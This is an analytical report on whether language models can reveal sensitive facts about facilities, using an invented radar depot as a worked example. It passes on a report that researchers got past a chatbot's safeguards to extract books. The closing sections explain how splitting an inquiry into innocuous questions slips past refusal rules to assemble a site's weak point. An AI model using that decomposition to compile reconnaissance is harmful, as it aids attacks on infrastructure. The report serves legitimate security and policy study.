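Researchers test whether a model repeats its training data by giving it the opening of a passage from that data and checking whether it continues exactly as the original does. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) counted a passage as memorized only if the model's next 50 tokens (about 25 words) were all correct. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

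Testing whether a model knows a fact takes more steps. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the text leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it either to finish the sentence or to answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model got most of its answers right on either task. Without showing the text, they then asked four questions about the fact, in two wordings and two directions. They counted the fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

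The direction of a question affects whether a model can recall a fact. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at that club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when a question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model had stored the connection but could not always produce it. At Marrowick, a document might state what the depot holds, while someone looking for a weak point would ask where the reserve radar is, which reverses that order.

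A fact may be stored in a model's weights and still be hard for a user to extract. Prompting the model with the text that surrounded the fact in its source helps, but someone who has the paragraph before a sensitive sentence probably has the sentence too.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, with access to all 825 gigabytes of its training text. A model ten times larger could complete about 19 percentage points more of the test passages. To check that larger models were not just better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

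The models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times in the training data, but the rate rose steadily with repetition, for passages that appeared up to 900 times. It also rose with longer prompts. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token opening and 65% after 450 tokens. These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

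Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a similar pattern for facts. They asked models trivia questions and counted the training documents that named both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

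Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice to check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. The second time, they left out the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The document counts were rough, since only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked contained useful information, but the retraining is good evidence that repetition causes models to learn facts.

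When few documents mentioned a subject and its answer together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. So if only one photograph connects the Dunlin to Quarry Road, a model could be trained on a thousand pages about each without learning that there is a Dunlin on Quarry Road.

### Room in the weights

A language model can store far less than its full training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. As the amount of data increased, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

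At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. The comparison is loose, because text can be compressed and a model also uses its weights for grammar and reasoning. The rate also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small models that memorized random labels.

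When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then started to learn general patterns. But limited capacity alone doesn't keep a particular fact out, because a large model could hold billions of facts as small as "The yard is empty at weekends." Whether the model had enough exposure to that fact during training matters more.

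### Whole books

Averages can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each step calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a probability of 0.1% or more as memorization. This threshold is stricter than it may seem, because a model with a 90% chance of getting each token right would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

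Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel when given only the opening words.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing memorized text, but they don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. After the researchers got around its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes produced entire books nearly word for word, in one case 95.8% of the text.

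A famous novel is close to the best case for memorization because so many websites copy and quote it. Hardly any document about a depot is copied or quoted that often. There may be exceptions, such as an accident report that hundreds of news sites reprint, but an average over all documents about depots would not reveal them.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have overrated the privacy risk of models repeating their original training text, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they reviewed, 48.4% were about models leaking training data, while very few were about models gathering scattered public facts. They do take seriously the risk from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, usually repeated several times. If the Marrowick contractor fine-tuned a model on its maintenance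 logs, the model could memorize details that no public website contains.

### Rare facts in newer models

Newer models store far more facts than those Kandpal and colleagues tested. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, but only 11% or 12% when they could reason first.

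The facts from the least-read fifth of articles were nearly as likely to be in the weights as those from the most-read fifth, but much harder to recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-read articles | Least-read articles |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from thinking | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

These facts were obscure only by Wikipedia's standards. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard. They wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagreed, such as a birth date that one page gives as August 26 and another as August 27. The best of 32 models gave both versions for 52.4% of the questions, gave one version for nearly all the rest, and failed on only 2.4%.

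Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources elsewhere supported both answers, so those scores don't show how well models remember facts that appear on a single obscure page. Results also varied by subject. On questions about government and civic affairs, which are probably the closest to planning notices and tenders, the average model gave both answers only 12% of the time and failed about a third of the time.

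When models gave only one version, it was usually the one that more documents supported. This makes weaknesses especially hard to find, because they are often temporary exceptions. If twenty pages imply that the reserve radar is at Marrowick and one tender implies that it will be away for the summer, a model without search will probably place it at Marrowick in July.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested the limits of what models can recall by putting 1,400 questions to 201 models. Li sorted the questions into seven levels according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. On the hardest level, a typical model answered about 8% correctly and the best answered 22% to 28%, partly by guessing. Li chose those questions because a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could not answer them, so the scores don't measure how many obscure facts models know in general.

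In Li's comparison of model sizes, each tenfold increase added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Among models of the same size, those released in 2026 had memorized hardly more facts than those from 2023, even though models have become much better at reasoning since then. Developers can evidently train a small model to reason well, but it still has to store each arbitrary fact separately.

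### Which site facts a model would have

On this evidence, a model would probably have stored a site detail that many pages repeat and would probably not have stored one that appears in a single tender. The second prediction is less certain, because Carlini and colleagues found some memorization even of text with only a few copies. For the invented depot, the likely results are:

| Fact | Where it appears | Would a model have it without searching? |
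|---|---|---|
| What a Dunlin radar does | Books and many websites | Almost certainly |
| The contractor has a depot near Marrowick | The company's website and repeated job adverts | Possibly |
| The depot is on Quarry Road | One photograph, with a caption about a race | Very unlikely |
| The radar will be away from June to August | One tender and one planning notice | Very unlikely, and impossible if both appeared after training |

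A model may, however, know a good deal about the history, units and general purpose of a large, famous site such as a major naval base, because encyclopedias, newspapers and official reports may describe it thousands of times. But a fact that appears on thousands of pages has little practical obscurity, and a model that repeats it adds little to what a search engine offers. The greatest concern would be a detail that many pages repeat but that few people have noticed is sensitive.

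### Invented answers

A model may make up an answer when asked about a fact it lacks. Li describes asking models about a hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. A user unfamiliar with the contest could not have told from the answers alone which model to believe.

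Models sometimes make up details, which limits how much harm they can do from memory. Someone who asks when the Marrowick yard is empty may get a precise schedule that is entirely fictional. They must check it against other sources, which is most of the work they hoped to avoid, and if they don't, their plan may fail.

An invented answer can also cause harm. If the model names the wrong yard, an attacker might go there, and the workers would have no reason to expect it. A security officer might mistake a lucky guess for a leak and investigate staff who did nothing wrong. If someone posts the answer online, a later reader or model might treat the post as independent confirmation.

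Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may have guessed them. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking let models answer questions about 5% to 20% of the facts that they did not appear to have stored, perhaps through inference or educated guesses. Many facts about sites are easy to guess. Most small depots close at weekends, so a model may be right that Marrowick does too without having stored anything about it.

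Some newer models decline to answer more often when they are unsure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% on Li's questions, while the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%. Li attributes the drop mostly to more cautious answering rather than lost knowledge. A model that declines when it doesn't know invents fewer dangerous falsehoods, but the answers it does give are more trustworthy and therefore more useful to someone with bad intentions.

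### Joining stored facts

A model that has stored all the relevant facts still has to connect them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could work out something that none of their training examples stated. The researchers gave a city a code name and fine-tuned models on examples that stated only its distances from named cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In a similar test, models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased.

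This shows that deleting every explicit statement of a secret from the training data may not be enough, because a model can sometimes reconstruct it from indirect hints. But the conditions were very favorable, since the researchers fine-tuned the models on many examples that all pointed to the same city. The Marrowick items would be a handful of pages among billions. Even in the experiment, the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complicated problems.

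Other experiments test "two-hop" questions, which need one fact to find another. For example, a model might learn that the contractor keeps its radar at Depot 4 and, separately, that Depot 4 is on Quarry Road, and then be asked which road the radar is on. To answer immediately, it must identify the depot and use that to find the road without writing anything down. If it may write out its reasoning, it can first write "Depot 4" and then only has to recall which road that depot is on.

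In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, so the models could not already know the answers. When a question required combining two facts from separate documents, the models did no better than chance without written reasoning, but succeeded when they could write out the steps. They also succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same document, and could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they knew from their original training.

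The last result suggests that a model may be able to use common knowledge, such as what a reserve radar is for, to interpret a newly learned detail, even when it can't connect two obscure details. Marrowick would require several connections between obscure details.

Newer models are better at connecting well-known facts without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that required two facts, compared with about 10% for the much older GPT-4, and 34% of those that required three. Many web pages repeat these facts, so the improvement may not carry over to facts that rarely appear in a model's training data.

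Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so for ordinary users the limits on latent reasoning matter less than the limits on recall. Suppose a conclusion needs five facts, each from a different little-read Wikipedia article. At Gemini 3 Pro's recall rates for stored facts, and if the failures are independent, the model would recall all five about 10% of the time when answering immediately and about 40% of the time with thinking. If one fact appears only in a local planning notice, the model will probably have to guess it.

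### No test on real sites

No published study appears to have asked models for sensitive facts about real military or infrastructure sites, without search, and compared the answers with what the sites' owners know, so the predictions about depots rest on tests with other kinds of facts. Anthropic's photograph test is closer in subject, but it measures whether a model can recognize where a picture was taken, which is a different ability from remembering when a yard is empty.

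As in a trial with human researchers, site owners would have to grade the answers privately. They would also need to ask the same questions about places that don't exist. If a model answers with equal confidence that a real depot and an imaginary one close at weekends, its correct answer about the real depot is poor evidence that it remembered anything.

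## Experiments with models that read and search public material

A model that can search the web or read documents its user uploads can use a planning notice without having memorized it. Reading the material and connecting the facts in it still takes work, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how people could misuse AI models, argues that the cost of this work protects people and facilities more than secrecy does. Much of the material is free online, cheap to buy, or already in an intelligence agency's files, but analysts who can make sense of it have been expensive. If models do that work cheaply, small groups could carry out investigations they could never have staffed, and large agencies could use data they have never had time to examine.

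The team tested models on three intelligence tasks, all of which concern people rather than facilities.

### Linking accounts and locating people

For the account-linking test, the team generated posts across four social media platforms by members of two invented protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. A model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort the people into those an intelligence service would want to watch, their close associates, and bystanders. The 200 tasks had three levels of difficulty. The hardest tasks included more irrelevant material, and the invented people in them took more care to hide.

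Anthropic's own Mythos Preview linked accounts best at every level of difficulty. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did about as well on the easy and medium tasks but worse on the hard ones. In this test, a model took about 11 minutes to work through a file that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read, though no analyst attempted the tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the posts were repetitive and unnatural, and uses the scores to compare models rather than to estimate how they would do on real accounts.

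The photograph test used real images from the website Flickr. The table compares the models' results with the published scores of GeoGuessr players:

| Model or player | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr's top division | 151 km | Not given |
| GeoGuessr's Gold division | 1,714 km | Not given |

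The comparison is rough because the players could look around in the street scenes they saw, which gave them more information, while some of the Flickr photographs weren't taken on streets. But a set of images from after the models' training gave similar results, so the models weren't simply remembering the photographs.

Even the best model's guess was off by more than a kilometer for three out of four photographs. Someone who gave it the picture of the Marrowick charity race might learn which part of the country to look in, but would need other evidence to find the yard.

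In the text test, models with a search tool tried to locate 1,697 Twitter users from their posts. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of them, or 8%, within a kilometer of home. The team then looked at how:

| What gave the location away | Users |
|---|---|
| The user named a place, such as a dormitory, a street or a zip code | 95 |
| Slang, local events, transit lines, sports teams and similar hints | 17 |
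| Probably nothing, because the model named a city center and the user happened to live nearby | 23 |

Most of the successes therefore came from noticing something the user had more or less stated. Models located 17 users from indirect hints, about 1% of the total. Counting a success when any of the six models was right also overstates how well this would work in practice, because a person with six different answers wouldn't know which to believe.

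The search tool blocked any query that contained a user's pseudonym or quoted their posts, which may have limited the models' performance. Anthropic suspects that models with unrestricted search and more time would do better. The models did try to identify the users. One user had written a memorial post that gave a grandmother's surname, and two models searched for the surname and genealogy records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family but placed the user about 90 kilometers from their actual home. Each step was sensible, but someone who saw only the final answer would have had no warning that it was wrong.

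The team acknowledges it did not measure uplift directly. Anthropic's evidence that models help people with such work comes from actual misuse cases that its Threat Intelligence Team reported separately.

### Building a profile from a name

Staab and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that large language models could infer attributes such as location and occupation from what people write online. *Profiling for Pennies* repeats one of their examples. The writer complains about waiting to make a hook turn, a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne. The writer also mentions the price of "34d," a bra size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks*, a program from the early 1990s, after school. From these details, a model can infer that the writer is a woman in Melbourne aged about 45 to 50.

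All of those clues are in one text. *Profiling for Pennies* also covers clues spread across several sources, and divides exposure into three levels by how much work a discovery takes. At the first level, a page states the fact outright, such as the address of a contractor's depot. At the second, a reader infers it from a single source, such as what the Marrowick bus timetable implies about weekend work. The deepest level, which the paper calls "aggregated mosaic information," requires several sources, as the summer weekend gap does. The 60 people who rated examples for the study judged the deeper levels to be more invasive.

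The researchers then built a program that starts with only a person's name and employer. It writes search queries, scores the short preview of each result, and opens only pages that look relevant, new and valuable enough. It extracts facts from these pages, checks that they concern the right person, and adds them to a profile, correcting or deleting earlier entries as needed. After each round, a model identifies gaps in the profile and conclusions supported by combining several sources, and uses both to plan the next searches.

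They tried it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and gave the same task to three doctoral students. The program ran with several models:

| Investigator | Facts per person | Facts correct | Sources per person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 13 | 21 minutes |
| Program with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 12 | 5 minutes |
| Program with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 | 14 minutes |
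| GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 8 | 71% | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 15 | 18 minutes |

A run with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. The students found at least as many sources as the program did, although the paper concludes that the program surpasses human experts. They recorded about one fact from each source, while the program with Gemini recorded more than seven. The program therefore did better by extracting more from each page, and perhaps by recording details that the students thought too trivial to mention. The students made no errors, whereas the program's profile contained about seven false statements that a user would have to find.

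Models without web search produced almost no correct facts. Even for scholars with an unusually large public record, the useful details were on the web and not in the models' weights.

In a second trial, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. One volunteer had posted about cafés near work in one city and often posted from another city at weekends. The program inferred the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough income from the times, places and restaurant prices, and the volunteer said this was accurate. No single post contained those conclusions, so the case is good evidence that a search agent can produce a true compilation. But it is one selected case, and the accuracy figures combine all three levels of exposure, so they don't show how often the deepest conclusions are right.

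Lermen and colleagues provide better evidence about which part of the work a model improves. In a test separate from their web searches, they matched forum accounts to a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles and adjusted each method so that 99% of the matches it reported were correct. A method adapted from research that predates language models found 0.1% of the true matches. A search that used a model to turn each profile into numbers, then looked for profiles with similar numbers, found 4.4%. When a model also read the closest candidates and reasoned about them, the search found 45.1%. Most of the improvement came from comparing candidates after the search, which people using an ordinary search engine have to do themselves.

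Their search agent did less well on interviews with 33 scientists after Anthropic had removed some identifying details. It named nine of the scientists correctly and two incorrectly, as far as the researchers could tell. It refused or gave no name for the other 22.

### Reading, leakage and luck

All of these tests mark a model's answers against the truth. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, shows that such a score can be badly misleading about how much public information reveals. A model may answer correctly because the public record supports the answer, or because it guessed. The formula that separates these possibilities is

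Acc = L × RA + G

Acc is accuracy, the share of all questions that a reader, human or machine, answers correctly. L is the leakage rate, the share of all questions whose answers can be found in or inferred from the public record. RA is reading accuracy, the share of those questions that the reader answers correctly. G is the share of all questions that the reader answers correctly without support from the record.

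Suppose an examiner asks 100 yes-or-no questions about the Marrowick contractor's depots, and public documents support the answers to 20 of them, so L is 0.2. A careful reader gets 18 of the 20 right, so RA is 0.9, and leaves the other 80 blank. A careless reader gets 8 of the 20 right, so RA is 0.4, but answers "no" to the other 80 and gets 48 of those right. If the contractor then removes every revealing document and the careless reader answers "no" to all 100 questions, 60 of the answers are right.

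| | L | RA | G | Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Careless reader | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Careless reader, nothing revealing left | 0 | None to measure | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An attacker would be much better off with the careful reader, whose 18 answers all rest on evidence. Judged by accuracy alone, though, the careless reader seems three times as good, and the contractor seems more exposed after it removes the documents.

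The formula still counts a reader's lucky guess on any of the 20 answerable questions toward reading accuracy, so an examiner also has to check the reader's evidence.

### Sixteen invented firms

Al Ameen applied this analysis to 16 synthetic firms, each with private facts and an 18-month public record. The records included interviews, job postings and other documents like those real firms leave behind. A bank of 128 questions covered what a competitor or hostile state might want to know, such as whether an acquisition was pending. Across all the firms, 1,842 answers could be scored.

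Four language models and two versions of an analysis program that Al Ameen wrote were tested on the questions. The language models received each firm's entire record, and the program uses no language model to answer. For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six systems gave a correct answer for any firm. For 19 of those 56, none attempted an answer. These included how many months a firm's cash would last and how long it would take to approve an alternative supplier.

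At most 56 questions were unanswerable from the records, since a better reader might have found something that all six missed. The number fell from 61 to 56 when Al Ameen added the latest reader. The four language models were small or mid-range, so a stronger model might lower the number further.

Guessing the usual answer for firms in general, without reading anything, scored 479 out of 1,842. All four language models scored lower, having been instructed to leave a question unanswered if the evidence was insufficient. Al Ameen's own program scored 512, but it had labeled 465 of those answers as guesses. Most of the guesses were a "no" to questions such as whether a regulator was investigating the firm. That answer is correct for most firms, but firms seldom announce that nobody is investigating them, so the program had not learned it from the public record.

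Al Ameen then added 64 articles, mostly columns and interviews, that stated 363 of the missing facts:

| Reader | Correct with the original records | Correct with the added articles |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the usual answer | 479 | 479 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 212 | 445 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 185 | 440 |
| Gemma 4 | 148 | 351 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 254 |

The models hadn't changed, so their improvement came from what the records now contained. An owner who wants to know how exposed a site is would therefore have to examine what is public about that site, because knowing a model's general ability would help little.

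Even a genuine quotation did not reliably show that an answer rested on evidence. The models had to cite the record for each answer, and most of their quotations were genuine. Auditors checked correct answers that accurately quoted the original records, and found that the quoted text established the answer 65% of the time for Gemini, about 30% for Gemma and Mistral, and 3% for Llama. The other quotations were usually on the same topic but didn't settle the question, or were unrelated to it. With the added articles, the quoted text established the answer between 48% and 90% of the time. A model's answer about Marrowick may therefore be a guess even when it accurately quotes a real tender.

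In a similar test with 16 synthetic people, guessing the most common answer was right 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the firms. Nobody has measured how often such guesses are right for military or industrial sites, where routines such as closing on weekends may be just as predictable.

### Replacing facts with vaguer ones

Al Ameen also tested whether the owner of a public record could protect a fact without lying or deleting it. The method replaces a specific statement with a true but less specific one. For example, a sentence about who has final approval over major decisions would name "senior governance" instead of the board of directors. Other edits replaced a number with a range, or a date with a broader period.

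The experiment used 188 facts that Al Ameen had inserted into the firms' records, each stated in only one place. Coarser wording hid 186 of them from the analysis program, and deletion hid the other two. After these changes, the four language models could not recover any of the facts they had found before. Deleting all 188 sentences worked equally well, but coarser wording changed 40% fewer characters and left no suspicious gaps. Adding harmless true sentences around the facts to distract a reader had no effect.

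This was an easy case, as Al Ameen acknowledges, because editing the only statement of a fact is bound to hide it. In the test with synthetic people, each fact appeared in two records, and deleting one record protected nothing. An owner has to find edits that together block every route to the secret. Database designers faced the same problem when one item belonged to several sensitive sets.

At Marrowick, replacing the job advert's mention of the coast's one reserve Dunlin with "radar equipment" might be enough. The advert would still attract technicians, but readers could no longer tell that the trailer in the photograph mattered. The edit would fail if readers could learn from another page that the coast had only one reserve, or if someone had saved the old advert.

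Changes meant to hide information can also attract attention. Al Ameen describes a retailer whose sequential order numbers let investors estimate its sales. When the retailer started skipping numbers, people noticed by placing orders at timed intervals. Changes worked better in a military case, where an audit found that routine flight filings had let an adversary anticipate a third of bombing missions. Revised procedures reduced that to one in twenty.

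### How far the results apply to sites

Mireshghallah and Li distinguish between inferring a hidden attribute from material a model already has and collecting scattered facts across the web. Of the privacy papers they classified, 5.8% were about inferring attributes and 0.2%, or about three papers, were about collecting scattered facts. Those papers were about personal privacy, where volunteers can confirm what a model finds, but the owners of a radar depot would be far less willing to confirm findings about their site.

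Finding the right documents may be harder for a site than for a person. The program in *Profiling for Pennies* opens a page only if the preview seems relevant to its target. This works for scholars because their names appear on most of the pages that matter. A preview of the Marrowick bus timetable would mention neither a radar nor the contractor, so the program would probably discard it. A search agent might keep the timetable if it were already looking for who works at the yard on weekends, but much of the skill lies in deciding to look for that.

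This difficulty disappears if a user supplies all the documents, and the account-linking and synthetic-firm tests become more relevant. The firms are the closest match to a site, because a firm's record also consists of documents written by different people for different purposes. But Al Ameen's documents were generated, so the share of questions that could not be answered from them cannot be used to estimate how much real depots or power stations disclose.

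The tests also don't show what happens when someone searches many sites for the few that have a weakness. In most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues assumed that every account had a match, and they warn that wrong answers become more of a problem when true matches are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 depots have a gap like Marrowick's, and that a model detects 9 of them but also reports a gap at 5% of the other 990. It would report about 59 gaps, about 50 of them false. At $3 a depot, the search would cost $3,000 and leave the user with 59 depots to check instead of 1,000. This supports Anthropic's argument about cost, even though most of the reported gaps don't exist.

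None of these experiments compared people who had a model with people who had only a search engine. The doctoral students and the program worked separately. A student who used the program to collect leads might have done better than either alone by removing its mistakes, or might have accepted false statements that they would never have written themselves.

### Tests that involve infrastructure

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, includes requests for information about military bases and critical infrastructure that would aid hostile reconnaissance. Some are for details that could reveal classified capabilities when combined with public data. The graders judge whether an answer appears to release sensitive information, not whether it is accurate, because checking every detail is not feasible. A model that invents a convincing floor plan can therefore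 get the same score as one that provides the real one. The benchmark can measure how readily a model answers, but not whether an attacker would learn anything true.

A study by Ward, Doctor and Vilter, summarized in the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Plotting an Attack on Infrastructure Used to Require a Team* (2026), comes closer to measuring help with real infrastructure. It examined how people with different skill levels could use public data, mapping tools and generative AI to study a target. Even low-skill users could identify a facility's basic characteristics from free satellite images. With generative AI, they drew more sophisticated conclusions and produced more advanced plans than the researchers would normally expect from untrained people.

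This is the right kind of comparison because it separates what the images provide from what AI adds. But the University of Nebraska at Omaha's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, scores or an error rate, and it compares the plans with what untrained people would usually manage rather than with a control group's work. A sophisticated plan may also be wrong, for example if an untrained user misreads a satellite image and a chatbot produces a detailed, well-written plan based on that mistake.

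## How refusal rules treat factual questions

A model that can compile facts about a site may refuse to do so when asked. But most examples in developers' published rules involve instructions, such as how to build a weapon, while someone compiling facts about Marrowick would ask factual questions, such as when a bus runs.

### What the published rules cover

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior." OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, encourages models to answer sensitive questions thoughtfully but says they should never provide, for example, "detailed instructions" for building a bomb.

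Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* make a similar distinction for the company's chatbot. Gemini should not produce answers that "encourage or enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm." That wording could include a dangerous fact, but the examples are instructions for self-harm, for buying illegal drugs, and for building weapons. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies to users, also gives "providing instructions" for making or obtaining illegal substances as its example of helping someone break the law. In a section mostly about computer security, it forbids content that helps disrupt other people's "infrastructure or services." It also forbids tracking people without their consent. Neither document has a rule about the locations of facilities or mentions whether it matters that information is already public.

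Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about sites. Users may not use its products to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure such as power grids and water treatment facilities, or to "interfere with the operation of military bases and related infrastructure." These rules depend on the user's purpose, so they cover requests for facts as well as instructions if the user is planning an attack. But they don't mention locations, staffing or maintenance dates, and the user's purpose isn't clear from a question about a bus.

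Anthropic's policy explicitly restricts compiling information about people. Users may not "compile, aggregate, or enrich personal data from multiple sources" to build profiles that they sell or pass on without the subjects' agreement, if this serves some other prohibited use. They also may not compile dossiers to harass, watch or harm someone. Neither ban is limited to private data, so a profile made entirely from public web pages could break the rules. The policy has no equivalent rule for places. Compiling a file on the manager of the Marrowick depot in order to harass him would break the rule on dossiers, but compiling a file on the depot itself could be prohibited only under the more general rule against interfering with military infrastructure.

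A usage policy also differs from a refusal policy. Anthropic enforces its usage policy partly by monitoring use and suspending accounts, so a model may answer a question before anyone discovers that the user was breaking the rules. The company also notes that a blocked answer does not by itself mean that the user did anything wrong. Published rules are also a poor guide to what models do. In tests for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI found that models usually complied with requests to mark targets in drone and satellite images, though it did not specifically evaluate the models' accuracy.

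### The case for concentrating on steps

The argument for worrying more about instructions than about facts is reasonable for a single fact, but each part of it is weaker for a compilation. The argument is that detailed steps let people do things they otherwise could not, while public facts seem to add nothing because anyone can look them up. A model that refused to give facts would also fail many honest people in order to inconvenience a few dishonest ones.

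Instructions matter most when the method is the hard part. Knowing that a poison exists doesn't enable anyone to make it, but a tested recipe could save months of failed attempts. Attacking a place can be different, because the method may be ordinary and the attacker may mainly lack information about the target. RAND's specialists concluded that planning an assault takes detailed, recent facts about the site. At Marrowick, a smuggler with a boat needs no instructions to exploit a weekend when a failed radar will stay broken. If a model refused to explain how to evade radar but revealed when the coast had no reserve, it would still give the smuggler the more useful information.

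Most individual public facts add nothing when a model repeats them, as RAND's survey suggests. Refusing to give out a bus timetable achieves little when the company has posted it at the stop. But a model can also combine public facts into an answer that no publisher has stated, such as that the coast will lack a reserve radar on summer weekends. Without the model, a user would have to find five documents and realize how they fit together.

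Even a model that only finds the documents, and leaves the user to interpret them, removes some of the effort that made the facts obscure. The uplift depends on how hard the documents were to find. It would be close to zero for the bus timetable, but could be large for the photograph of the charity race, whose caption doesn't mention a radar.

The strongest argument against refusing such questions is the effect on honest users. Suppose that 100,000 people a year ask a chatbot about buses to industrial estates, and that ten of them are investigating a military supplier. An unusually good filter might stop nine of the ten and wrongly refuse only 1% of everyone else. It would still turn away about 1,000 honest users, and the nine it stopped could get the same information from the timetable at the bus stop.

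This argument is weaker when the question is "When is the Marrowick coast least closely watched?" Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask that, although a journalist investigating poor planning or a town council member might. Refusing would therefore do less harm, and it would withhold a conclusion that the user can't simply look up.

But such a refusal would mainly stop people who need the most help, because those who don't know what makes a radar depot vulnerable have to ask the broad question and rely on the model to identify what to look for. Anyone who understands radar maintenance, as a foreign intelligence service would, can ask about jobs, roofs and buses and put the answers together without the conclusion appearing in the conversation.

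### How harmless questions get through

Suppose that a user asks a search agent five questions about Marrowick over several days:

| Question | Who would normally ask it | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Are there any technician jobs in Marrowick? | A job seeker | The contractor keeps the coast's only reserve Dunlin there |
| What building work has the council approved on Quarry Road? | A neighbor | A workshop will lose its roof from June to August |
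| Which contracts is the radar company advertising? | A local haulage firm | A radar trailer will be in storage inland while its workshop is closed |
| Are there any photographs of the Quarry Road charity race? | A runner | The radar company's yard is on Quarry Road |
| Does the workers' bus to Quarry Road run on Saturdays? | A new employee | The yard is probably empty at weekends |

All five questions look like ones for an encyclopedia or a local information desk. Developers train models to refuse using examples of harmful and harmless requests, and harmful instructions often have recognizable features, such as a dangerous product or a request to avoid detection. But a question that begins with "where" or "when" has the same form whether it is about a castle or a radar, so the decision to refuse has to depend on the subject. In four of these five questions, the subject is something ordinary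 (a job, a building, a race or a bus).

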